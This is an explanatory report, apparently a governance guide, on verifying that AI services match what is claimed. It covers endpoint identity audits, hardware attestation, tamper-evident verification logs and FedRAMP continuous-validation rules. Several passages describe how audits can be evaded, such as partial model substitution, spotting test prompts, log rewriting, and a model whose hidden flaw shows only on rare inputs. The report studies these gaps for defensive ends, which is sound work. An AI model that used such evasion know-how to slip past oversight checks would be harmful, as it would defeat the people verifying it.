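In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, each a company's service for one of four Llama models. They used a stricter 1% false-alarm rate and flagged an endpoint only if it failed at least half of ten tests. Eleven endpoints failed, far more than chance would explain. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang, a member of the team, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the team disclosed the connection and did not share the research with any of the companies before publication.

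A flagged endpoint differs from the reference but is not necessarily worse. In a coding test, the size of the statistical difference explained only about 39% of the variation in how much accuracy differed. The agency would need to rerun its own tests to find out whether a change affects its claims.

Later studies found weaknesses in the test. In experiments for *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the test detected quantization of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and it did little better than chance when a simulated supplier replaced only a fifth of the answers. A supplier could therefore save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model, with little risk of this test detecting it.

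Mei and colleagues designed a test for such partial substitution. They send the supplier 200 ordinary prompts, run the claimed model on their own computer, and measure how unlikely that model would be to produce each answer. After adjusting for differences in the supplier's configuration, they count the answers that are still very unlikely. On 26 endpoints that apparently ran the claimed model, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. When a substitute wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But in one setting, where the substitute was the claimed model's previous release, the test almost never detected it, even when it wrote 25% of the answers. This gap is serious because an older release is an obvious choice for a supplier that wants to cut costs unnoticed.

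This test needs the weights, so it does not work for closed models. If the agency rents a closed model from a reseller, it can use the developer's API as the reference. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, asked models to choose from short lists of items such as letters, numbers or colors. Even when asked to choose at random, models differ in which items they pick most often. The team collected 5,000 reference answers per model and then used 250 requests for each audit, at a cost of $0.003 to $0.048.

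For four models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the audit reached the correct decision more than 99.5% of the time. This figure mainly measures how well the audit detects substitutes, because it averages 15 substitutes with one honest case. A 5% false-alarm rate would lower it by only 0.3 percentage points, but would give an agency that ran the audit daily about 18 false alarms a year. Changed settings can also trigger an alarm when the model is the same. Miao and colleagues note that their test cannot by itself distinguish a substitute model from an added search tool or a hidden instruction, so after an alarm the agency has to ask the supplier what changed.

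If the agency buys directly from the developer of a closed model, it has no independent reference and can only compare the service's current outputs with earlier ones. *You've Changed* (2025) does this by comparing the linguistic features of text samples collected at different times. Chauvin and colleagues' much cheaper method looks for very short prompts where the model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two words. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so one word appears every time.

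Their check uses five such prompts and asks each three times. If the two words are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same word all three times on about a quarter of the prompts, but it will do so on all five prompts in only about one in 1,000 checks. In tests on nine small open-weight models with deliberate changes, the method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 90% of the time. Gao and colleagues' test did so 61% of the time at a similar cost.

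Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 commercial endpoints every day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One was a switch of Mistral models listed in Together AI's changelog, and two others may be related to another entry there. The causes of the remaining five are unknown, so the study does not give a false-alarm rate for real services.

The method works best at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from its API in the version dated October 21, 2026, and earlier versions already rejected non-default values for recent models. An agency that rents one of those models directly from Anthropic cannot run the check as designed. It could still collect the kind of answers that Miao and colleagues collected and compare them with an earlier set.

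A dishonest supplier could also recognize the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. An agency that asks for a random color 50 times a day is easy to spot. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic, and its test needs only one answer from the supplier per prompt. The claims agency could mix invented claims with its real ones to serve as test prompts.

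Monitoring services could do some of this work for agencies. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) introduces one that tests endpoints continuously and produces change alerts and audit trails for compliance staff. But no test of this kind is equivalent to a hash, because a model with a hidden flaw that appears only on a few unusual claims could give normal answers to every test prompt.

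### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation comes closer to a hash check, because a processor reports what software it has loaded. It typically works as follows:

1. The chip maker builds a secret key into the processor and issues a certificate that lets others recognize its signature.
2. The processor computes a hash of the software as it loads. This hash is called a measurement.
3. The agency sends the processor a new random number.
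4. The processor signs the measurement and the random number with its secret key.
5. The agency checks the signature and compares the measurement with the value it expects.

The random number prevents the supplier from reusing an old report. For the signed report to cover the model too, the measured software has to hash the weights when it loads them and include that hash. The agency's encrypted connection also has to end inside that software. Otherwise the supplier could attest one server and process the claims on another.

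Someone the agency trusts must also inspect the software that the expected measurement identifies. A valid signature shows which program the processor loaded, but not whether the program is secure or the model sorts claims correctly.

AI models mostly run on accelerators, specialized chips such as Nvidia's, so attesting only a server's main processor is not enough. Current accelerators offer some of the necessary protection, but *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the March draft for frontier laboratories, identifies several gaps. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected area of the main processor, so a flaw there could undermine the accelerator's protection too. Current accelerators also cannot prevent an attacker from combining several permitted operations to leak data.

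Commercial vendors also exclude physical attacks from their threat models, but the supplier or its data center has physical access to the chips. Attestation therefore gives more assurance against a careless supplier or a remote intruder than against a supplier willing to tamper with its own hardware.

Thiergart and colleagues point to a 2024 research design, Ascend-CC, that does not rely on the main processor, but they warn that new hardware security features take years to develop. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying model properties and computing workloads among the field's unsolved problems. For now, an agency can ask its supplier for attestation reports, but it should find out which chips and files they cover.

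### Contracts and supplier reports

The agency must rely on the supplier for the remaining evidence, and a contract can specify what the supplier must provide. In its discussion of SA-9, NIST recommends service-level agreements that describe measurable outcomes for controls and remedies if a provider falls short. The claims agency could require a pinned model, notice before any change to the weights, filters or hidden instructions, and permission to run its own tests. It could also ask for the results of the supplier's hash checks and for reports by independent assessors.

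A contract gives the supplier a reason to be honest and the agency a remedy if the supplier is not, but the agency still needs a way to detect a breach. The agency should therefore compare the supplier's reports with the results of the agency's own tests. If the model's test answers change sharply on a day when the supplier reports no changes, either the test or the report is wrong, or the report leaves something out.

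The supplier's reporting schedule also limits how current the agency's information can be. Suppose the supplier hashes its weights every hour but reports the results once a month, five days after the month ends. The agency's latest result is always between five and 35 days old. If a check starts failing just after a reporting period ends, the agency may not learn of it for 35 days, even though the supplier could have known within an hour.

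Resellers can add to the delay. If the developer reports monthly to a cloud company, which includes the results in its own monthly report, the agency's information can be more than two months old. If the control has failed since then, a dashboard that relies on those reports would still show it as passing, even if it refreshes every hour.

The agency can shorten the delay by asking the provider to report failures within an hour and send routine results every day through an automated feed. It should also set a maximum age for each inherited result and treat older results as inconclusive, as it does with its own missing results.

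## What must a verification log contain to show ongoing compliance?

A verification log must store each result with the time the check ran and what it covered. An organization needs both details to set a maximum age for a result.

A verification log records which checks ran and what they found, whereas the event log that most systems already keep records what happened in the system, such as a login or a change to a file. If an administrator replaces a model's weights at 1:40 p.m., the event log records the file change at that time, and the verification log records a failed hash check at 2:00. Investigators need both logs because the event log can identify the account that made the change, but only the hash check compared the new weights with the approved ones.

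The two logs also tend to have different readers. Nakrani (2026) notes in *AuditWeave* that existing monitoring tools serve the engineer who runs an AI system, whereas a reviewer has to trace one conclusion back to its evidence and confirm that nobody altered the record.

### What the audit controls require

The audit and accountability (AU) family in SP 800-53 mostly covers event logs. NIST defines an event as any "observable occurrence in a system", so an organization can list completed checks among the events it logs under AU-2. The rest of the family then applies to those checks too.

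| Control | What it requires | What this means for check results |
|---|---|---|
| AU-2, event logging | Choose which events to log and explain why they are enough for later investigations | Log every run of a check, including the ones that pass |
| AU-3, content of records | Record what happened, when, where, its source, its outcome and who or what was involved | Name the check, the asset, the tool and the result |
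| AU-8, time stamps | Use system clocks with a chosen precision, and state the time in UTC or with its offset | Keep clocks close enough to put a failure and its repair in the right order |
| AU-9, protection | Protect records and logging tools from unauthorized access, changes and deletion | Keep the people who run the servers from editing the results |
| AU-10, non-repudiation | Provide irrefutable evidence of who performed certain actions | Sign each result, and each approval of an expected value |
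| AU-11, retention | Keep records for a chosen period | Also keep the old approved hashes and test code that explain the results |
| AU-12, generation | Make chosen components produce the records | Include every collector, and the scheduler |

AU-3 applies even to low-impact systems, according to Tarleton State University's *AU-3*. SP 800-53B includes the stronger protections, AU-10 and the AU-9 enhancements for separate storage and cryptographic protection, only in the high baseline. An agency with a moderate-impact system, such as the one that sorts benefit claims, would have to add them itself.

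An organization that buys its checking software can also ask the developer for usable records. SA-15(13), which NIST added in August 2025, requires developers to log chosen events in a secure format and at a level of detail that the organization specifies. NIST's reason, reprinted in myctrl.tools' *SA-15(13) Logging Syntax*, is that such requirements make it easier to connect an application's audit records with operational data.

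### One complete record

The table shows a full record from a daily check of the weights on one server, with the 64-character hashes shortened.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | 4,217 |
| Control | SI-7, detection of unauthorized changes to information |
| Check | Comparison of weight hashes, started by the daily schedule |
| Asset | Server 5, main weights file |
| Expected value | 9c41…e07b, from change approval 318 of December 1, 2026 |
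| Observed value | 27da…51f6 |
| Test code | Version 2.4.1, with the hash of the code |
| Time | December 3, 2026, from 14:00:00 to 14:02:20 UTC |
| Result | Fail |
| Signer | Checking service, key 12, with its digital signature |
| Previous record | Hash of record 4,216 |
| Repair | Ticket 881 |

AU-3 does not require a log to record the expected value, the observed value or the version of the test code. An organization can add them through the enhancement AU-3(1), which lets it specify additional information to record. With both values, an assessor can repeat the comparison instead of trusting the word "fail". If someone later finds a bug in the test, such as version 2.4.1 skipping part of a file, staff can use the version number to find every result that version produced and mark it as inconclusive.

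The ticket number links the failure to its repair. When the server passes again, staff should add a new record that refers to record 4,217 and leave the old one unchanged. If they changed "fail" to "fixed" in the old record, the log would no longer show that the server had failed.

The signature shows that someone used key 12, so its value depends on who can access that key. If server 5 held the key, an intruder there could sign false passes. A separate checking service should hold the key, although that service still relies on reports from the server's collector.

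Some designs replace most readable entries with hashes. For example, the 2025 proposal *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* gives every record the same number of fixed-length fields, one of which links the record to a larger chain or tree. These records take up a predictable amount of space, but a reader needs the original files to understand them.

### Detecting altered records

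The "previous record" field joins the records into a hash chain, which reveals deletions that signatures on individual records do not. If someone changes or removes record 4,216, the hash stored in record 4,217 no longer matches. To hide the change, the person would have to rewrite record 4,217 and every record after it.

A hash chain is slow to check. To confirm that an old record belongs to the chain, an assessor who knows the newest record's hash has to recompute every link between the two records. In a log of a million records, that could mean computing a million hashes.

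A Merkle tree makes this much faster. The logging software builds the tree as follows:

1. It computes a hash of each record.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and computes a hash of each pair.
3. It repeats the second step with the new hashes until only one is left, which is called the root.

Each round halves the number of hashes, so a million records need 20 rounds (2^20 is 1,048,576). To prove that a record is in the tree, the organization gives the assessor the record and the 20 hashes it is combined with on the way to the root. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the 20 hashes take up 640 bytes. The assessor combines the hashes in order and compares the result with the known root. If anyone has changed the record, the two will differ.

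Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. Crosby and Wallach designed such a log in 2009, and *Right to History* (2026) reports that it needed only 3 KB of proof for 80 million events. Certificate Transparency, a public system that records the certificates websites use for encryption, also uses Merkle trees. Its logs also provide consistency proofs, which show that today's tree contains all of yesterday's records in the same order.

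Processing the log takes little computing time. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) describes software that processed more than 130,000 records a second. Eight servers checked hourly produce about 70,000 records a year, which that software could process in about half a second.

That speed also helps a dishonest insider. Someone who controls the whole log could change a failure to a pass, rebuild the tree in under a second and replace the root, and every proof would then work. The organization therefore has to give each root to someone the log's operators cannot overrule, such as an independent assessor or an outside time-stamping service. The holder stores only 32 bytes and a date for each root. If the organization later presents an altered history, its root will not match the one the holder received.

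If the organization sends the root to the holder once a month, an insider has up to a month to rewrite a new record. Sending it every day shortens that period to a day with almost no extra work. The holder should also ask for a consistency proof each time, to confirm that the new tree extends the old one.

NIST's AU-9(1) enhancement calls for storing logs on media that nobody can overwrite, and AU-9(2) calls for storing them on a physically separate system. AU-9(4) limits who may manage the logging because, NIST explains, administrators who are being audited could make the records less reliable by interfering with the logging or changing the records.

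### Missing records

The organization has to compare the log with the schedule to find checks that never ran, because neither a chain nor a tree reveals them. A check that is due every three days should leave about 122 records a year for each asset. If the log has only 119 for an asset, the three missing records are a finding, even if all 119 show a pass.

The timing of missing records also matters. Three isolated missing records leave three gaps of six days between results, while three in a row leave a single gap of 12 days, so a fault can go unnoticed for much longer. A report should therefore include the longest gap as well as the number of missing records.

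The log should include the test schedule. Otherwise someone could change the interval from three days to seven after a bad month, and 52 records a year would look complete. The log should also include retries. If a tool repeats a failed test until it passes and stores only the last result, the log will contain the right number of records and no failures.

A check can also run without leaving a record, for example because the disk is full. AU-5 requires an organization to alert chosen staff when logging fails and to take any further actions it has defined. NIST lists overwriting the oldest records as one possible action. That may be acceptable for routine events, but in a verification log it destroys the evidence from the start of the period. A better choice is AU-5(5), which calls for an alternative place to log when the main one fails.

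The software should also write each record to permanent storage before it reports that the check is complete. Otherwise, a crash can erase a result that a dashboard has already counted. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) studies this problem for records of AI policy decisions and treats each record's durability as an explicit part of the design.

### From records to a claim about a period

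Suppose an organization checks the weights on eight servers every day for 90 days, so 720 results are due. The collector on one server is off for 20 days, which leaves 700 results. Another server fails six daily checks in a row and then passes. The other 694 results are passes.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of checks passed | 694 passes out of 720 due | 96.4% |
| Missing results | 20 out of 720 due | 2.8% |
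| Known time in failure | Six daily failures in a row | Between five and seven days |
| Time to repair | From the first failed check to the next pass | Six days |
| Full coverage of assets | Servers with every result that was due | Seven of eight |

Dividing by only the 700 results received would give a misleadingly high pass rate of 99.1%.

The time in failure is a range because daily checks do not show when a fault began or ended. The server's fault lasted at least five days, from the first failed check to the sixth, assuming that nobody fixed it and broke it again in between. It lasted at most seven days, from the last pass before the failures to the first pass after them. In general, *k* failures in a row at an interval of *T* mean a fault of between (*k* − 1)*T* and (*k* + 1)*T*. The event log may narrow the range by showing when someone replaced the file.

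An average repair time can mislead if it includes only finished repairs. An organization that fixes nine faults in a day each and leaves the tenth open for three months would report an average of one day. The log should list open faults separately, with their ages.

Pooling results from many controls causes a similar problem. If an organization runs 100 checks on the same schedule and one fails all year, the overall pass rate is still 99%. The reader needs to know which control failed and for how long.

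The organization could claim from these records that it found the approved weights in 694 of the 720 checks due, that one server ran other weights for five to seven days, and that it has no results for another server for 20 days. That statement is much more useful to an authorizing official than "99% compliant".

### Evidence from people

Some controls do not produce values that software can compare. For a review of a planned model change, for example, the record has to include the reviewer's name, the version of the document they read, the date, their conclusion and their reasons. A hash of the document identifies the version, and a signature under AU-10 makes it harder for the reviewer to deny the approval. If several people handle the evidence, AU-10(3) covers the chain of custody, which NIST describes as documenting each person who handled the evidence, when and for what purpose.

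*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) breaks the European Union's AI law down into activities that an assessor can carry out. It separates process-based evidence, such as documents and management procedures, from tests of how a system behaves. It also labels each activity by whether it concerns the data, the model, the organization's processes or the final product. If an organization labeled its log entries in both ways, it could quickly see, for example, that all its evidence about the model consisted of documents.

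Morgan (2026) proposes that every control have an owner, a verification schedule, and a status of "supported", "partially supported" or "unsupported", depending on the evidence. Morgan would also store the model version, dataset identifiers, settings and policies together so that a reviewer can reconstruct the conditions behind a decision. "Partially supported" would suit controls such as CM-3 that software can only partly check. Morgan has not tested this conceptual proposal in an organization.

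### OSCAL

An assessor who receives logs from 20 suppliers in 20 formats will spend much of their time converting them. NIST's Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) provides common formats for controls, security plans and assessment results. NIST also publishes the SP 800-53 catalogue in OSCAL, so a result can point to the exact control it concerns.

NIST's *OSCAL Assessment Layer* explains the format for results, which suits both a one-time assessment and continuous checks. Each results file must refer to an assessment plan, which in turn refers to the system security plan. The file has separate places for what the assessor did, saw and concluded:

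- The assessment log lists the actions performed, with their start and end times.
- An observation holds one piece of evidence, whether it counts for or against compliance.
- A risk describes a weakness.
- A finding draws on observations and risks, and can give the status of a control objective.

For the failed hash check, the comparison on server 5 would be an observation. The finding would be that the system did not meet the SI-7 statement, and the risk would be that an unapproved model might sort claims wrongly. NIST's *Assessment Results Model v1.2.2 XML Format Index* has fields for most of the rest of the record, including an observation's subject, its source (a tool or person), the relevant evidence and the time of collection. OSCAL Compass, an open-source project, gives an example observation from a security scanner. It contains the name of the check (which tests whether a server has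 disabled an old file system), the state "fail", a time stamp and a reference to the server in the inventory.

A results file can also state when its results expire. An organization could use this field to enforce its maximum age.

NIST's OSCAL has a separate format for the POA&M, the list of open weaknesses. Each entry records the risk, the repair plan, the status, and any decision to treat the finding as a false alarm or accept the risk. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, also expects a POA&M to list the staff, technology and money needed for the repair and a completion date. The POA&M format uses the same structure for risks as OSCAL's format for check results, so software can copy a failed check into the POA&M.

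OSCAL does not make a file tamper-evident. Software must give the file a new identifier and modification time whenever its contents change, but someone who tampers with it can leave both unchanged. The organization still needs signatures and an outside party to hold the root. OSCAL does let the organization record a hash for evidence stored elsewhere, as NIST's *Assessment Plan Model v1.2.2 XML Format Index* explains.

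### Extending OSCAL to AI

OSCAL has no standard fields for an AI metric or its threshold. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) proposes 16 additional properties designed for the EU AI Act, the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Cilla Ugarte founded Venturalítica, which develops the software tested in the paper.

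| Question | Properties |
|---|---|
| What does the check measure, and what counts as a pass? | Metric, comparison operator, threshold, severity |
| When and how does it run? | Life-cycle phase, enforcement mode, evaluation method, evaluation window, type of target |
| Why does it exist? | Links to a risk, its treatment, a policy and an objective |
| Why is the pass mark acceptable? | Risk acceptance criteria, justification of the threshold, record of consultation with stakeholders |

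The last row would also be useful for SP 800-53. An assessor often sees that an organization filled in a control's blank with "30 days" or "95%" but not why it chose that value. These properties would record the reason alongside the result.

The software has three layers. In the policy layer, a compliance officer writes the checks in an OSCAL file, which developers store beside the model's code. In the evidence layer, seven probes collect information while the training program runs. They trace the code, hash the data and weights, list the software libraries, describe the computing environment, record hardware use, estimate carbon emissions and verify enforcement. The enforcement layer uses a library of 104 functions to calculate each metric, then compares the result with the threshold. It writes an observation and a finding for each check, plus a risk and a POA&M item if the check fails.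 Depending on the enforcement mode, it then only logs the failure, issues a warning or stops the program.

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues first tried this on a credit-scoring model trained on a public German dataset of 1,000 people. They used five checks. "Disparate impact" is the rate of an outcome in one group divided by the rate in another, so 1 means equal rates. "Demographic parity difference" is one rate minus the other, so 0 means equal rates.

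| Stage | Check | Value | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Class imbalance | 0.429 | Minimum 0.20 | Pass |
| Before training | Disparate impact by gender | 0.818 | Minimum 0.80 | Pass |
| Before training | Disparate impact by age | 0.286 | Minimum 0.50 | Fail |
| After training | Accuracy | 0.795 | Minimum 0.70 | Pass |
| After training | Demographic parity difference by gender | 0.012 | Maximum 0.10 | Pass |

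The team reduced the gender gap by giving each training example a weight of *P*(*g*)*P*(*y*)/*P*(*g*,*y*), where *g* is the person's gender and *y* is the outcome. This gives more weight to combinations of gender and outcome that are rarer than they would be if the two were unrelated. The reweighting did not reduce the age gap, so the age failure remained an open item in the POA&M. In blocking mode, that failure would have stopped the training.

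The gender result before training is doubtful. The paper's table gives a ratio of 0.818, but its text reports rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, with a ratio of 0.787. That is below the 0.80 limit, so the check should have failed. The rates also appear to be the shares of people with *bad* credit, who make up 30% of this dataset. The shares with good credit, 64.84% and 72.32%, have a ratio of about 0.90, which clearly passes. The record has to include the underlying rates and state which outcome they count, because an assessor could not have noticed these problems from the word "pass" alone.

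The second trial used a ready-made model that outlines 105 anatomical structures in CT scans. The software produced 37 observations on three measures of accuracy, broken down by patients' age and gender, and listed the model's software libraries. The paper gives none of the accuracy values, so the trial shows that the software can run on a very different kind of model but not how well that model performed.

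All the OSCAL files passed a check against version 1.2.1 of NIST's format. The check covers only structure, so a file can pass with incorrect contents, as the gender ratio shows. Programs that do not recognize the new properties ignore them. This keeps the files compatible, but another tool could accept a file without reading its thresholds.

The software covers only the period before a system goes on the market, which is its main limitation for continuous verification. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues define properties for later monitoring, but the tool that would use them is hypothetical. They have not tested language models, and they report no trial in which an assessor used the files. They show that OSCAL can carry results from AI tests, but whether it saves assessors time is still unknown.

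### Wrong tests and unlisted assets

A complete and unaltered log can still be misleading, because it cannot show that the organization chose the right tests. In the credit-scoring trial, the log revealed the age problem only because someone had written a check for it. Without that check, the log would have contained four passes and no failures for the same model.

Assets missing from the inventory cause the same problem. If a developer copies the model to a ninth server and nobody adds that server to the inventory, the schedule includes no checks for it. The log can then show 100% coverage even though the ninth server is never checked. To find that server, the organization needs a separate source, such as a network scan or its cloud provider's bills.

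Tamper evidence does not show that records are true or useful, because it protects false or irrelevant ones just as well. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* says of its own logging system that logs can support oversight but do not by themselves fulfill an organization's legal obligations.

### The privacy cost of storing prompts

Assessors may want to see the prompts behind a result, especially when they judge a filter or investigate an attack. But a prompt to a model that sorts benefit claims could disclose a person's illness, income and address. NIST warns that audit records can reveal personal information, "especially if the trail records inputs". AU-3(3) requires an organization to limit the personal information in its records to elements identified in its privacy risk assessment.

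Many checks, such as hash checks and filter tests that use invented claims, need no real prompts. But staff monitoring for attacks may need the exact wording of a suspicious request. The organization could keep full text only for requests that raise an alarm, and delete it after a set period. Recording whole conversations may count as a session audit under AU-14, and NIST tells organizations to consult lawyers, privacy officials and civil liberties officials about such audits.

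Deletion conflicts with a log that nobody should alter. One solution is to log only a hash of the prompt and store the text elsewhere. If the organization later deletes the text, the log's chain or tree remains intact, but nobody can recheck a result that depended on the deleted text. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for grant applications, in which the evaluation record includes a hash of the application that a reviewer can compare with the original file in the agency's submission system.

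A plain hash does not always hide the text. If a prompt is only a ten-digit claim number, a modern graphics card can hash all 10 billion possibilities within minutes and find the match. The software should therefore add a long random value to each prompt before hashing it and store that value with the text, so that deleting both makes guessing impractical.

The organization should also restrict who can read the stored prompts. FedRAMP's *Monitoring, Logging, and Auditing* (2026) includes an optional measure that gives people access to log data only when they need it and only as far as their role requires. Even with such limits, stored prompts may be covered by a subpoena or a freedom-of-information request, both of which NIST mentions when it discusses how long to keep records. Prompts that the organization never stored, or has already deleted under its retention policy, do not carry that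 risk.

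## How do US authorities use continuous verification when they approve AI services?

FedRAMP assesses a cloud service once so that each agency does not have to repeat the whole assessment. An agency that wants to rent an AI model can rely partly on the supplier's FedRAMP certification, but one of its own officials must still accept the remaining risk and sign an authorization to operate. FedRAMP also called its own decision an "authorization" until May 2026, when it changed the term to "certification".

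FedRAMP, which the General Services Administration runs, has two routes to certification. The older one, Rev5, is named after the fifth revision of SP 800-53, and a provider using it explains how it meets each control in a baseline. The agency announced the newer one, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025. A provider using 20x demonstrates a shorter list of outcomes and tests them every few days.

FedRAMP sorts certifications into four classes. Class A is an entry level, and Classes B, C and D roughly match the old low, moderate and high levels.

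### The Rev5 route

A Rev5 provider has traditionally written a system security plan with a passage on every control in its baseline. An independent assessor compares the plan with the service before approval and again every year. According to FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), assessors have usually reviewed a rotating selection of controls each year, and the current rules still let some controls go three years without an assessment.

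Assessors must review other controls every year. For a Rev5 Class C service, these include SI-7 (integrity), AC-6 (least privilege) and SI-10 (input checks), but not CM-2 (baseline configuration) or CM-3 (change control). An assessor could therefore confirm each year that a provider checks its model's weights against an approved version, without reviewing how the provider approves versions. FedRAMP recommends assessing every control every year, which would close this gap.

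The process has also been slow. FedRAMP (2025) reported that, at the start of the 2025 fiscal year, final approval was taking more than a year and sometimes nearly two. Just over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years. By the time an AI company is approved, it may well have replaced the model it described in its plan.

Between assessments, most Rev5 providers scan for vulnerabilities once a month. But FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) notes that Rev5 has let providers leave the documents in their packages unmaintained for up to a year.

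The value of a plan also depends on the decision that follows it. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that FedRAMP approved a large Microsoft cloud product although the company could not fully explain how it protects sensitive data. Government reviewers had complained in 2024 about a lack of detailed security documentation, so a faster or more automated check would not necessarily have changed the outcome.

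### Key Security Indicators

A Key Security Indicator is a short statement of a security outcome that a 20x provider must demonstrate. The provider chooses the measures that achieve the outcome and the metrics that show it. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46 indicators in ten groups and relates all but one, which concerns executives' support for security, to SP 800-53 controls.

One indicator, Validating Resource Integrity, largely overlaps with SI-7. Its full text is "Use cryptographic methods to validate the integrity of machine-based information resources." FedRAMP relates it to 14 controls and enhancements, including SI-7, SI-7(1) on integrity checks and CM-14 on signed components.

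A company that supplies a model to the claims agency could meet this indicator by running the same hash check that the agency ran when loading models on its own servers. Its metric might be the share of loads that passed each day. For Class C, FedRAMP (2026) requires at least two automated methods for each indicator, so the supplier could add a scheduled comparison of the stored files with their approved hashes. The rule does not require the methods to be independent. If both read the approved hashes from the same list, an intruder who changes that list defeats both.

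A good result on the indicator does not prove that a provider meets all 14 related controls. One of them, AC-18, covers wireless access, and a provider could hash every file correctly but have no rules for its wireless networks. The indicator for least privilege relates to 52 controls and enhancements. A control can also belong to several indicators, as SI-7 does, which appears again under one about automatically restoring a system's intended state.

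The controls linked to an indicator can change while the indicator stays the same. On October 13, 2026, FedRAMP increased the number of controls linked to Validating Resource Integrity from seven to 14 without rewording the indicator. An agency that translates a provider's results into SP 800-53 controls for its own authorization has to keep that translation up to date.

FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) explains how the number of indicators fell from 60 to 46 in the May preview of the new rules:

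- Ten indicators about FedRAMP's own procedures, such as reporting incidents and sharing data, became ordinary rules.
- Four indicators about staff training became one.
- The separate indicator for phishing-resistant multifactor authentication disappeared, and its content moved into the indicator for passwordless login.

Participants in the second 20x pilot had found it confusing to see FedRAMP's procedures listed as security indicators, which probably explains most of the reduction. The cut therefore removed little work. Providers still have to deal with more than 150 rules besides the indicators, and FedRAMP warns readers not to confuse the number of rules with the number of indicators.

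### What the pilots required

FedRAMP piloted 20x at the Low level in 2025 and at the Moderate level from November 2025 to the end of March 2026. The pilot rules in FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required providers to complete their checks of machine-based resources, such as servers and software, at least every seven days at Low and every three days at Moderate. Providers at both levels had to complete their checks of everything else, such as staff training and written procedures, at least every three months.

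Providers had to treat any problem that a check found as a vulnerability, and track and fix it under the same process as a software flaw. They had to treat failures of the checking process the same way. For example, if a collector stopped reporting on one server, the provider had to handle the missing results as a vulnerability even if the server was secure.

The pilot also changed what assessors examined. They had to examine the checks themselves, including whether they worked, whether anyone could tamper with them, and whether they covered every resource on the provider's list. For the model supplier, an assessor would read the code that compares hashes and confirm that it runs on every server that loads the weights. Assessors could rely on screenshots, configuration dumps and other static output only to judge the process that produced them, since a screenshot shows one setting on one machine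 at a moment somebody chose.

This approach costs money. FedRAMP acknowledged in a draft of the standard that the approach would add a burden, but expected providers to gain business value from it.

FedRAMP (2026) received 14 qualifying submissions for the Moderate pilot and concluded that providers could build automated checks into their existing tools. Reviews went faster when providers stated clearly what would make a check fail, and when assessors had reviewed the code behind the checks. However, assessors were unsure how deeply to test and how much to cover, so two assessors could have examined the same service with different thoroughness. The recap is FedRAMP's account of its own program and includes no figures on the faults that the new checks found.

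### Which intervals survived

FedRAMP released its Consolidated Rules for 2026 on June 24. They cover both routes and keep the pilot's main intervals. The table combines those with the intervals for detecting vulnerabilities from FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026). Providers may check more often than these intervals require.

| Activity | Class A | Class B | Class C | Class D |
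|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks of machine-based resources, 20x | 1 month (recommended) | 7 days | 3 days | Not yet set |
| Checks of machine-based resources, Rev5 | No such certification | 1 month (recommended) | 1 month | 1 month |
| Checks of other resources | Not required | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Vulnerability detection on samples of similar machines (recommended) | 14 days | 7 days | 3 days | 1 day |
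| Vulnerability detection on everything likely to drift from its intended state (recommended) | 3 months | 1 month | 14 days | 7 days |
| Vulnerability detection on everything else (recommended) | 6 months | 6 months | 1 month | 1 month |

FedRAMP tells providers to "verify and validate" the status of their resources, so the required checks cover both implementation and effectiveness. On the 20x route, a Class C provider that checks every three days would find a lasting fault a day and a half after it begins, on average, compared with about 15 days for a Rev5 provider of the same class that checks monthly.

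The difference between the required and recommended checks is not entirely clear. FedRAMP defines vulnerability detection broadly enough to include verifying and validating resources, but sets separate intervals for detection and for verification and validation. For an AI service, comparing hashes clearly belongs in the first row. Searching for new ways to get past a prompt filter seems to fit better under vulnerability detection, where the intervals are longer and only recommended. A provider could reasonably test its weights every three days and its filter every 14 days.

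Even when an applicable rule is only a recommendation, a provider that does not follow it must explain why and describe the resulting risk to customers.

### Failed checks and repair times

The Consolidated Rules still treat a failure in the checking process as a vulnerability, and they apply the same principle to documents. If a provider changes a control and forgets to update its description, FedRAMP counts the outdated text as a vulnerability that the provider must find and fix.

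The recommended time for repairing a weakness depends on how much it could harm agencies, whether it is likely exploitable, and whether an attacker could reach it over the internet. The provider rates the potential harm on a scale up to five. If a weakness has the highest rating, is likely exploitable and is reachable from the internet, the recommended time is four days for Classes A and B, two days for Class C and 12 hours for Class D. This time is counted from when the provider has evaluated the weakness, and a partial fix is enough if it lowers the rating.

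Suppose a Class C supplier finds unapproved weights on an internet-facing server and gives the problem the highest rating. The wrong model may have answered requests for up to three days before the check and could continue for two more days after the evaluation. An agency that cannot tolerate five days of answers from the wrong model would have to negotiate a shorter period in its contract or keep a second model ready.

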